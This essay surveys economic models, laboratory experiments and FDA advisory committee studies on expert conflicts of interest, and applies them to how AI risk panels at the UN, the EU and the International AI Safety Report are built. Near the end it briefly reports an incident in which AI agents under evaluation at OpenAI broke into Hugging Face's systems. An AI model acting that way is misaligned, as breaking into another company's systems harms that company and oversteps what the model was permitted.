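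The count works because it ties the experts' reputations together. If it shows that 10 of 20 experts have interests that favour "dangerous", but 11 say "dangerous", somebody has reported against his interest and the public can't tell who. All 11 then share the credit if the system proves dangerous and the blame if it proves safe. Each expert therefore gains by siding with his evidence, whatever his interest. If the auditor had named the conflicts, only the expert who reported against his interest would get the credit or the blame.

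In a small panel, the count gives away too much about each member. For a single expert it amounts to naming him.

| Number of experts | Reward when conflicts are named | Reward under secrecy | Reward when only the count is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 4.75 |
| No limit | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The count beats secrecy only from ten experts upwards, and at ten the difference is negligible.

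A larger reward matters only if it changes what experts do, and Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that it does so only in a limited range of cases. In the example, suppose the amount an expert loses by reporting against his interest varies evenly between zero and one fifteenth of the value of a perfect reputation. If the auditor names the conflicts or keeps them secret, every expert follows his interest. If the auditor publishes the count, everyone following his interest is still an equilibrium, but with at least 18 experts there is also an equilibrium in which some follow their evidence. The proof requires the largest possible loss to be between about 6.6% and 7.5% of the value of a perfect reputation. Below that range, full honesty is an equilibrium even if the auditor names the conflicts. No such range exists if the average test is right more than about 72% of the time.

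### Why the count is enough to read the reports

If the experts would behave the same way in either case, a decision-maker who has their named reports and knows how many of them lean each way learns nothing more about the risk from being told which expert has which interest. Suppose there are two experts, one who leans towards caution and one from industry. Expert A says "dangerous" and expert B says "safe". If A is the cautious one, both have followed their interests, and their reports cancel out. If A is from industry, both have reported against their interests, which makes each report more convincing, but the reports still cancel out. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this holds for a panel of any size.

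The person seeking advice should compare the number of "dangerous" reports with the number of experts whose interests favour that answer. If 23 of 40 experts say "dangerous" and only 20 lean that way, at least three have gone against their interests because of their evidence. Without the second number, she couldn't rule out that all 23 simply lean towards "dangerous".

The result can fail if the evidence doesn't fit this simple pattern. In the paper's counter-example, the same reports and the same count favour one answer by almost 2 to 1, but swapping the experts' interests makes them favour the other answer by more than 3 to 1.

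Two of the assumptions probably wouldn't hold for AI panels. The first is that outsiders can't already tell who has which interest. The employers, funders and published opinions of most AI specialists are easy to find, even if a body such as the UN's scientific panel on AI keeps its members' declarations private. Publishing only the count can't hide leanings the public already knows. It could still work for ties that outsiders can't see, such as private consulting contracts, if an auditor can classify them reliably for the question at hand.

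The other assumption is that the truth eventually comes out. If a regulator delays a system and nothing goes wrong, nobody may ever learn whether it was dangerous. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that publishing the count still gives experts some reason to be honest in such cases, because an expert's report looks better or worse depending on what his colleagues say. In a very large panel, this incentive is three quarters as strong as the one secrecy provides when the truth does come out. When it doesn't, naming and secrecy provide no incentive at first order. But they prove this only for the incentive when hardly anyone is honest, and don't show that honest reporting would be an equilibrium.

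For a panel of well-known AI specialists, I would publish the names of the members with conflicts, since withholding them would hide little. Publishing only the number of conflicted members is worth trying in a large panel where most ties are private and someone can later score the forecasts.

### Should the experts confer first?

Sealed reports stop experts from coordinating what they say, but also from encouraging each other. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) compares two experts who report separately with two who share their findings and send one joint message. In both cases, the experts want only to appear competent, and the truth is revealed later.

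In the earlier example, everyone put the chance of danger at 20%, and an expert who found danger kept quiet. But if he confers with a colleague who also found danger, they both put the chance at 58%. They now think a warning is more likely to be right than wrong, so they give one. If the system is dangerous, this happens 49% of the time, while experts who don't confer would never warn anyone.

If everyone had put the chance of danger at 40%, each expert would have reported his own test honestly without conferring, and conferring would have done harm. Experts with conflicting results would have fallen back on the general view and said "safe", so the decision-maker would not have learned that one of them had found a problem. Catonini and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, where some experts thought the shuttle was not ready to launch but the joint recommendation hid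 their view.

Experts should therefore confer when the general view is strong and report separately when it is weak. Conferring becomes more attractive as the panel grows, because many findings together can outweigh a strong general view. This advice applies to experts who care about their reputations. Experts who all want less precaution than the decision-maker may use a full meeting to hold back evidence, as in Wolinsky's example.

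### Getting an expert to say "I don't know"

Many questions about AI risk have no answer yet, but an expert who admits this may look incompetent. In *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018), good experts know the answer whenever the available evidence can provide one and can tell when it can't, while bad experts know neither the answer nor whether the evidence can provide one.

Suppose half the experts are good, half the questions are answerable, and each answer is as likely to be yes as no. If everyone were honest, a decision-maker who heard "I don't know" would put the chance that the expert is good at one third. An expert who guesses instead has an even chance of being right, in which case she will be sure he is good. So he guesses, even if she will be sure he is bad when he is wrong. Checking whether experts were right is not enough to make them admit ignorance.

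Backus and Little propose that the person seeking advice also find out whether the question was answerable. Anyone who has answered an unanswerable question must be a bad expert, since a good one would have known that it couldn't be answered. In the example, this check leads good experts to always admit when they can't answer, and bad ones to admit it half the time. An AI panel could ask other specialists to judge whether the existing tests could have settled a question, instead of waiting years to see who was right.

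### Advice that changes and advice that doesn't

An honest panel will change its advice as evidence accumulates, and the public may distrust it for doing so, but may also distrust a panel that never changes its advice. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) reports an online experiment on this with 262 participants. Advisers drew coloured balls from a hidden pot and told a partner in every round whether the pot was blue or red. The pot stayed the same throughout, so the advisers' evidence kept improving. Some advisers earned money only if their partner chose a particular colour, and the partners didn't know which advisers these were.

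In theory, participants with no other information should always follow the advice, because even possibly biased advice is better than none. When the adviser might be biased, they followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow advice that had just changed, and also less likely the longer it had stayed the same. When they knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did.

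The advisers made this worse by giving too much weight to the latest evidence. Unbiased advisers changed their advice an average of 3.7 times in ten rounds, compared with 2.6 times for an unbiased computer program that weighed all the draws so far. Partners who could draw a ball of their own each round were better at rejecting wrong advice and guessed no worse overall.

Kamijo and colleagues suggest that expert committees formalise and disclose how they reach their conclusions. An AI panel could say in advance which test results would change its advice, so that people would see a later change as planned rather than timid.

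### What the public hears first

Publishing information before the experts speak can also change how much they reveal. Suppose a developer's expert wants less precaution than the regulator does, and this preference is stronger the more profitable the system will be. A public profit forecast then changes how far the regulator can trust the expert, even though it contains no information about the danger.

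Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, work out how precise such a forecast should be. In their main example, the size of the bias is just under 0.025 after bad news about profits and 0.26 after good news, and it averages 0.08. If the regulator publishes the forecast in full, the expert's advice can distinguish five ranges of risk after bad news but none after good news. If she publishes nothing, it can distinguish three after either kind of news. Her best option is to publish one of two vague reports, which leave the expected bias at 0.028 or 0.140 and let his advice distinguish four ranges or two, respectively.

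If she keeps the exact forecast for her own use, her expected loss from imprecise advice is 0.0237 with the vague reports, 0.0259 with full publication and 0.0263 with silence. This modest improvement comes from avoiding the levels of bias at which the expert is about to lose a range.

This works only if the expert knows no more about the forecast than the public does. That is plausible for the spending agencies and official economic forecasts that Jain and Roy also discuss. But a developer's expert probably knows more than the regulator about the system's commercial prospects, so a vague report would not change what he expects.

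## Do people behave as the models predict?

The arrangements described so far work only if the experts and the decision-maker reason correctly about one another. Economists have tested this in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly with one expert and one decision-maker. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) summarises the results. As Crawford and Sobel predicted, an expert with a larger bias reveals less. But experts tell the truth more often than the equilibrium allows, and decision-makers believe them more readily than they should. A single expert therefore reveals more than the models predict, so a second expert has to improve on a higher baseline.

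### Two experts and two questions

Vespa and Wilson tested Battaglini's theorem that two experts biased in different directions can together reveal everything. Their participants were 249 students at New York University. In each round, a computer picked a point on each of two circles and showed both points to two students playing the experts. Each expert recommended a point on each circle to a third student, who knew both biases and made the final choice. In the rounds that counted for pay, players earned $20 if the choice exactly matched their own ideal and $8 less for every 45 degrees of distance, with a minimum of $5. Because circles have no ends, two reports could never point to an impossible state, a problem that arises when precaution has limits.

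The experiment compared three arrangements that are, in theory, versions of the same problem. Efficiency is 0% if the decision-maker does no better than she would without advice and 100% if she always finds the right pair of points.

| Arrangement | First expert's biases | Second expert's biases | Recommendations within 10° of the predicted direction | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert is unbiased on one question | 0° and 60° | 60° and 0° | 82% | 77% |
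| Partly mixed | −30° and 50° | 50° and 30° | 59% | 56% |
| Fully mixed | −45° and 45° | 45° and 45° | 49% | 39% |

In the first arrangement, the decision-maker only has to follow each expert on the question where that expert has no stake. Of 240 choices, 58 matched the exact pair, out of 129,600 possible pairs. In the other two arrangements, one choice in 665 did.

The experts behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Most exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, and on average they recommended something close to their own ideal. The decision-makers did worse, because in the mixed arrangements they had to use the experts' advice on one question to interpret their advice on the other.

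Suppose the right points are 100 and 200 in the fully mixed arrangement. The first expert exaggerates by his bias and says 55 and 245. The second exaggerates by twice his bias and says 190 and 290. Both experts lean the same way on the second question, so the gap of 45 between their figures there shows that the second expert exaggerated more. On the first question, the decision-maker should therefore take the midpoint, 122.5, and move half of that gap towards the first expert's figure, which gives 100. On the second question, she should take the midpoint, 267.5, and subtract half of the gap of 135 between their figures on the first question, which gives 200.

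The students treated each question separately. Where the experts leaned opposite ways, most averaged the two figures and gave more weight to the less biased expert. Where the experts leaned the same way, most took the lower figure and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. In the example, these rules give 122.5 and 200, so the students would get one question right. Both rules are sensible, and the second resembles the theorists' rule of acting on the lower of two figures. But the estimated weight that the students gave to the gap on the other question was close to zero, compared with one half in theory.

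The students lost more from errors within each question than from ignoring the link between the questions. In the fully mixed arrangement, the best rule that combined the questions would have reached 72%, because the experts' exaggerations were erratic. The best rule that treated them separately would have reached 59%, and the students reached 39%. So ignoring the link lowered the result by 13 points, and errors within each question lowered it by another 20. Some of those errors were possible only because the scales were circles. When both experts exaggerated a lot, the decision-maker sometimes went the wrong way round, which happened in 28% of cases.

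The low figures might also not last. Since the decision-makers averaged opposing recommendations, the experts could have gained by exaggerating even more. Each side's common behaviour was a best response to the other's only in the first arrangement, so only that result is likely to last as people gain experience.

The practical lesson for a chair is to combine the answers herself before anyone has to judge them. The two experts in the earlier two-hazard example are in the fully mixed arrangement, and asking one for the difference and the other for the sum puts them in the easy arrangement. A better chart won't have the same effect. When Vespa and Wilson showed both questions together on a single plane, the results hardly changed.

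Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an earlier version of the 2015 article, tested the same theorem in a much simpler setting. It had four equally likely states, left or right combined with up or down, and four matching actions. In their main game, when the state is left and up, the decision-maker earns 50 from the matching action and each expert earns 20. The first expert would earn 50 from left and down, and the second would earn 50 from right and up. But if the decision-maker takes "up" from the second expert's report, the first can only choose between 20 for "left" and nothing for "right", so he tells the truth. The second expert is in the same position if the decision-maker takes "left" from the first expert's report.

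When each expert always agreed with the decision-maker on one of the two questions, experts and decision-makers behaved much as the theory predicts. When Lai and colleagues removed that agreement in some of the states, both followed the theory less closely. Letting each expert speak on only one question helped most. Decision-makers then followed the advice almost every time, and experts were honest significantly more often, even in the states where they had been least honest.

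This remedy stopped working when the experimenters removed one of the four states. The two reports could now contradict each other by pointing to the missing state, and full revelation required the decision-maker to respond to that contradiction in an implausible way. She responded plausibly instead, and honesty declined. This supports the theorists who reject equilibria that depend on such responses.

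### Opposed members on one scale

A second expert did not help in the experiment closest to the running example. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* gave two committee members opposite biases of equal size, either small or large, on a scale from 0 to 1. The members reported at the same time. Some groups used an open rule, and others used a closed rule, in which one member made the proposal and the other only gave a speech. For comparison, some groups had a single member under the open rule.

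Krishna and Morgan's theory predicts that, under the open rule, the opposed pair of experts will reveal the state exactly for any bias up to 1/4, so the size of the bias should not matter. But in the laboratory, a larger bias significantly lowered the decision-maker's payoff under both rules, as Gilligan and Krehbiel had predicted from a less informative equilibrium.

At both levels of bias, *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* found no significant difference between having two members and having one. The article attributes this to a confusion effect. When two advisers contradicted each other, the decision-maker often ignored both. With one adviser, she tended to follow him and avoided the worst mistakes, because his advice rose and fell with the state. The opposed pair in the running example should cut her loss by two to three fifths, even when she allows for honest errors.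 But this works only if she treats their disagreement as information about where the truth lies, and many of the students stopped listening instead. The pair also looked no better partly because the lone adviser was more honest than the theory predicts.

The closed rule is supposed to draw out more information than the open rule, but to tilt the decision towards the member who makes the proposal. The students' decisions did tilt, but they were not better informed, so the decision-maker did better under the open rule. This is evidence against voting without amendment on a mixed committee's proposals. The experiment did not include a closed vote on a one-sided subcommittee's report, so the case for that remains open.

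### Committees that want to look able

Models of reputation have also had a mixed record. In the experiment by Renes and Visser, paying committee members for looking able did not distort their decisions, contrary to the theory. But raters gave higher marks to committees that went ahead with the risky project, as predicted.

About half of the members whose pay depended on their ratings varied their statements of confidence with the evidence they had seen, so the statements carried some information. When raters could see only the decision, they rated the members too low on average. They made better use of the statements and correctly discounted positive ones from members who had something to gain.

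Renes and Visser also review experiments relevant to how a panel should meet. Fehrler and Hughes found that making a committee's deliberations public discouraged open discussion and made members less willing to change their minds. Fehrler and Janas found that experts gathered more information when the decision-maker consulted them separately, but combined it better when they decided as a group. Meloso and colleagues found that lone advisers reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain, as reputation theory predicts.

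### Ties to one firm, and ties to several

Students in a laboratory have no careers at stake, so it helps to study experts who do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside specialists to vote on whether new drugs are safe and effective. Many members have financial ties to the sponsor, the company that makes the drug, or to its competitors. Since the FDA publishes transcripts and votes, researchers can compare the votes of members with different ties.

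The largest such study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covers 1,379 members and 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Its odds ratios compare the odds that a member with a given tie votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if a member without ties voted for the sponsor 60% of the time.

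| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sat on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties, so opposed interests seem at first to cancel out. Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), the journal's press release on the study, adds that members with ties only to competitors showed no detectable bias either. Members who received speaking fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than untied members to vote for the sponsor.

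The evidence that ties to both sides cancel out is weaker than the table suggests. The published p-values imply that the ratio for members tied to both sides could plausibly lie between about 0.8 and 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor. If the two estimates are roughly independent, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in three. The study shows that members tied only to the sponsor are more likely to vote in its favor, but it can't show that a second tie removes the effect.

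A member paid by two rival firms has conflicting interests, so he may simply have a bias close to zero. That would differ from the cancelling that the models describe. In Krishna and Morgan's model, each expert remains biased, and the decision-maker learns from the way one responds to the other. The voting data don't show whether a panel with one member from each camp gives better advice than a panel with two members from the same camp.

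It is also unclear whether a tie to a competitor makes a member oppose the drug. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, in the Journal of the American Medical Association, studied drug panels from 2001 to 2004. At the 18 meetings with a split vote and at least one member tied to a competitor, those members were 1.2 times as likely as the others to vote for the drug. Members tied to the sponsor were 0.74 times as likely, but that figure comes from only 11 meetings, and the true one could be above or below 1. If a competitor's consultants tend to favour new drugs in general, a chair who counts them as the sponsor's opponents is wrong about the direction of their bias, and the checking equilibria fail.

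Leaving out every member with a financial tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but it would not have reversed any result. The same article, however, describes a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Leaving out the consultants would have reversed the result for two of the three drugs, and the panel would have recommended taking them off the market.

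Later work has not settled whether experts' conflicts of interest affect their votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition, and a significant negative link when they used a broader one. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. One reason is that members with ties cast few votes. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* counted 476 votes at 34 meetings of the gastrointestinal drugs panel, and only 33 came from members tied to the sponsor.

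The result is much clearer for members of the public who speak at these meetings. According to Gentilini and colleagues, speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to speak in the drug's favour, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. These speakers don't vote or face a full day of questioning, and they may never appear again. Their testimony is the closest to cheap talk, and it is also where the influence of interests is most evident.

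### Removing conflicted members

Industry ties and expertise often go together. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara find that panel members with industry ties publish more and win more public research grants. They estimate that members with ties are more skilled and vote for the drug more often, but that removing the ties would change the votes only slightly. Cooper and Golec found that after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of panels fell sharply, and votes for approval rose rather than fell. The choice between an aligned adviser and an informed one therefore exists in practice as well as in the models.

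Excluding conflicts also works only for the ties that officials look for. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the members who speak for patients and the public. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of them was active in an organisation that drug companies helped to fund. At 11% of meetings, the sponsor was one of the donors. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. A decision-maker who relied on them to balance industry could not have known how independent they were, though the study doesn't show that the funding changed any votes.

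### Voting at the same time

In 2007, the FDA also changed how its panels vote. Members used to vote one after another, giving their reasons aloud. They now vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings held before and after the change, from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote under the old procedure and 26% under the new one. After the change, members also covered a wider range of topics, put more of their questions to each other and shared the speaking time more equally. The wider discussion explained most of the fall in unanimity, which suggests that members who can no longer watch their colleagues vote have more reason to ask for their views beforehand.

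The advice seems to have improved as well. Under simultaneous voting, a smaller share of the recommended drugs later left the market or needed the most serious type of warning label. But the share of members with conflicts also fell after Congress tightened the rules in 2007, so comparing the years before and after the voting change may mix the effects of the two reforms.

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate a model in which panel members learn by questioning the company and the FDA's staff, and decide together when to stop. Cutting the time for questions would generally make the recommendations much less accurate. Most panels behaved as if any single member could keep the discussion going, which Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues expected to produce longer and better deliberation. But relaxing that informal rule would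 help some panels and harm others.

Canen and Iaryczower estimate that seven of the fifteen panels eventually make the right recommendation more than 80% of the time, and that four do so less than half the time. The four weak panels had adequate evidence, but their members' preferences leaned so far one way that they were, for example, very good at approving good products and poor at rejecting bad ones. Members of the same panel differed little over any given product. Drug panels are therefore closer to groups of like-minded experts than to the pairs of opposed experts in the models, and their errors come more from a shared leaning than from conflict.

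### Do AI experts disagree because of interest or belief?

Votes alone can't show why members disagree. In Canen and Iaryczower's model, a member approves a product once the odds that it is safe are high enough, and when that happens depends on his starting belief and his dislike of bad approvals. Suppose one member starts at even odds that a product is safe and needs odds of 4 to 1 to approve it. Another starts at odds of 1 to 4 and needs only even odds. Each will approve when the evidence multiplies the odds by at least four, so they cast identical votes on every product, although one is averse to risk and the other is pessimistic. To tell them apart, a panel would have to ask each member both how likely he thinks harm is and how likely it would have to be for him to vote no.

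The best-known study of disagreement about AI risk covered only its likelihood. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people with opposed views in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants, all specialists in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The unworried ones, mostly generalists with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. A person would need evidence that multiplied the odds by about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%.

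Neither the worried group nor the unworried group moved much towards the other, even after weeks spent on the arguments. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them together. They estimated that one of the best would close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. The groups were closer on the chance of AI causing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the unworried group at 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come.

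This looks more like a difference in belief than in interest. The participants were forecasting, not recommending a policy, and the generalists had little to gain from a low figure. But this isn't conclusive, because nobody varied the participants' stakes. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to enter the field, and their careers then depend on the danger being taken seriously. The drug studies face the same problem, since industry ties are associated with both skill and favourable votes, but they have thousands of recorded votes by people with different ties. This study had only twenty-two forecasters, with most of the specialists on one side, so it can't separate the two explanations.

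People with no stake were not accurate either. In 2025, the institute checked the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. The typical generalist had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical specialist in 2030. An AI system did so in July 2025. The generalists, who had no stake, were further off, but this is only one question and is weak evidence about forecasts of catastrophe.

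If the disagreement is mainly one of belief, Che and Kartik's model of differing opinions fits better than the models of biased experts. It predicts that an adviser who disagrees will look harder for evidence. The institute asked people to exchange arguments in its exercise, so the exercise did not test that prediction.

### How far the evidence carries over

The students had an easier task than an AI panel would. The experts knew the right answer exactly, the decision-maker knew their biases in degrees or decimals, and everyone learned the result after each round. The students still ignored conflicting advice or failed to combine answers to two questions, and ministers might make the same mistakes. But ministers have staff who can do the arithmetic, and they can question an expert instead of reading a single number from him. The students' extra honesty may also not carry over to professionals,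 who might lie to protect a company's largest product rather than to earn a few dollars. Professionals also have reputations to lose, so the higher stakes could make them more or less honest.

Drug panels do work closer to that of an AI risk panel, but the FDA's specialists vote on trial data that everyone in the room has seen, under standards the agency has refined over decades. That shared evidence may be why members of one panel differ so little over a given product. Specialists on AI risk can start with odds that differ by a factor of 200, and they disagree about which tests would count as evidence. Their stakes also include donors, public commitments and shares in private companies, some of which a form designed to record consulting fees would miss. Most importantly, a dangerous drug on the market eventually causes injuries that someone counts, and those counts let researchers find that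 simultaneous voting was associated with better advice. For the gravest risks from AI, nobody will have such a count in time to correct the panel.

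## How are today's AI risk panels built?

Injury counts can reveal a drug panel's mistakes, but AI risk panels will seldom get that kind of correction, so more depends on how they are set up. Three large bodies now assess AI risk for governments, and they differ in whom they admit, how they divide the work, how they handle disagreement and what they publish.

### Who chooses the members

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. No country has more than two seats. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the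 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The European Union's scientific panel has a narrower job. It helps the European Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, particularly the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sets the panel's size at 60 experts, whom the Commission chooses for renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of the EU or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk to the whole Union.

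The third body exists to write a single document. After the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government asked Bengio to chair a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. He chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026 with a writing team of over 30. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed these advisers in July 2025. Many were officials, but Japan had chosen a senior Sony executive. The United States had chosen a lawyer from its Department of Commerce, but it is not on the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries, which may be incomplete.

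| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | European Commission | Chair picks writers, governments nominate advisers |
| Size | 40 | 60 | Over 30 writers |
| AI developers' employees | Admitted | Barred | May comment on drafts |
| Division of work | Seven subject areas, working groups as needed | A rapporteur for each task | Chapter leads under the chair |
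| Disagreement | "Broad consensus" text | Majority vote on alerts | Chair decides, advisers may add a note |
| Members' interests | Declared to the UN, not published | Declared, for publication | Names and employers published |

The UN panel and the safety report are not independent of each other. Bengio leads both. Two senior advisers to the safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, as does India's nominee to the safety report's advisory group. The UN's own nominee to that group, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026) also draws on the safety report for a central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

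A minister who reads the same warning in both documents should therefore not count it twice. In the testing example from "Who should sit on the panel, and how many?", one test that finds a problem justifies a precaution level of 0.67, and two separate tests that each find a problem justify 0.75. Two reports of the same test still justify 0.67.

### Admitting, barring or consulting industry

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reported in June 2026. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Of the other members, one is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, one co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and one founded Alibaba Cloud and now runs a Chinese research laboratory. No member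 works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Experts on the EU's panel may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, from the day they apply until their term ends. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) defines a provider broadly enough to include public bodies and people who give their systems away. The same rule would exclude at least six members of the UN panel, and might exclude five more, depending on whether their start-ups or institutes count as providers.

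The models partly support admitting industry employees to risk panels. Two experts with opposed interests usually tell a decision-maker more than two who lean the same way ("Do two experts with opposed interests reveal more than one?"). Barring everyone who works for a developer removes the people most likely to oppose members who want more precaution. American drug panels also lost expertise when the law excluded members with conflicts of interest. And a company's staff may know things about its systems that nobody outside does.

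That last argument is weak for the four on the UN panel, because the UN has accepted their conflicts of interest and gets rather little of the inside knowledge that would justify them. One runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, another leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and another is Salesforce's chief scientist. Only the Meta researcher's entry mentions frontier AI, the most capable models. Any member who knew of unpublished test results would probably need their employer's permission to share them. The panel's mandate is also to synthesise existing research, so inside knowledge can enter its reports mainly through members' judgement of published work.

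It is also not obvious which way these members lean. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it. A Microsoft employee might prefer a mild verdict and a Google or Meta employee a harsh one, but a harsh verdict could also lead to rules that burden all three firms.

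Panel size also matters. If 40 members each held one private test result and reported separately, they could all be honest only if nobody's bias exceeded 0.012. For 60 members the limit is 0.008. Adding industry members to balance campaigners does not relax these limits. The limits favour the EU's approach, but they assume that each member has private evidence, an assumption that fits neither panel well because panel members mostly read the same published studies. The members are closer to experts who know the same facts, and in that case opposed interests help, provided the decision-maker can hear the two sides separately.

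The EU's bar excludes people who work for developers, but not people whose salaries come from donors who want to reduce AI risk. Judging by the models, if the 60 experts lean towards precaution, the AI Office would probably learn little more from the panel than from its mildest member alone. The declaration form does cover both sides. Applicants must declare jobs, consulting and research money from the past five years, including money paid to their institution, from any company or non-profit organisation with an interest in the panel's work. Someone who left a developer the week before applying is eligible, but has to declare the job. The AI Office can use the answers to estimate which way the panel leans.

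One compromise would be to cap the number of industry members in each working group. In the two-expert models, a single opponent is enough to provide a check, so one or two industry members in a group of eight could supply much of the benefit without having the votes to block a conclusion. The cap would do little good unless readers could learn what those members had objected to.

The safety report's writers come from universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none lists a major AI developer as an employer. Eighteen companies and about thirty civil society organisations reviewed the draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They could propose factual corrections, but the writers decided what to change. Of the three arrangements, this one comes closest to hearing opposed parties without letting any of them decide.

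The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the principles and procedures for the first edition, does not require the team to publish reviewers' comments. This is a weakness because a campaign group can't answer a company's unpublished comment, or the reverse, and in the models opposed experts are so informative because they can reply to each other. The reviewers' labels can also mislead, since those listed under civil society include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

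### What the panels publish about interests

Members of the UN panel must tell the UN about any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. They also promise not to take instructions from any government. The public can see who employs them but cannot see their declarations.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the UN panel's preliminary report a week after it came out, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They objected that the UN asks for trust without giving the public the means to check, though they did not allege that anyone had captured the panel. The report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The article disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the outlet publishing the article has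 received money from the Omidyar Network.

The matter came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. No new rule on members' interests has come to light since.

A panel member's links to a funder are harder to interpret than a job at an AI company. Some early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid for research on the dangers of AI. A member with a grant from such a donor might have a motive to exaggerate the risk, a motive to protect the donor's investment, or neither. A useful declaration of interests would have to state what the money was for.

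Governments have also raised a conflict of interest unrelated to American companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but expressed concern about an expert nominated by Russia.

A passage on open-source AI in the *Preliminary Report* shows where declarations and recusals would help. It lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat as contributions to the field, and cites a post by Sberbank's own technology arm for GigaChat. The panel includes employees of Meta, Google DeepMind and Sberbank, as well as the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Most of these models are obvious ones to mention, and nothing shows that anyone slanted the passage. But a published recusal rule would let readers know whether those members had stepped back from drafting it.

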